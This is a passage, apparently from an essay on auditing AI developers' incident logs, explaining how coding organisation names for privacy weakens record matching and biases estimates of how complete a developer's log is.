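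Hiding more information makes the matching less accurate. Companies could replace the names of customers and affected organisations with codes, so that the neutral body could see when two entries referred to the same organisation without learning which one it was. But a misspelt name would produce a different code, and the body would miss the match. In California, Boden found only 74.4 per cent of his matches by requiring a set number of details to agree exactly. He found the rest through statistical scoring, with two people reading the records for doubtful pairs. If an auditor missed a quarter of the 24 matches in the earlier example, she would estimate a total of 133 incidents instead of 100 and conclude that the log held 45 per cent of them instead of 60. The developer's log would look less complete than it was, so the developer would have good reason to prefer that the neutral body see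 the real names.
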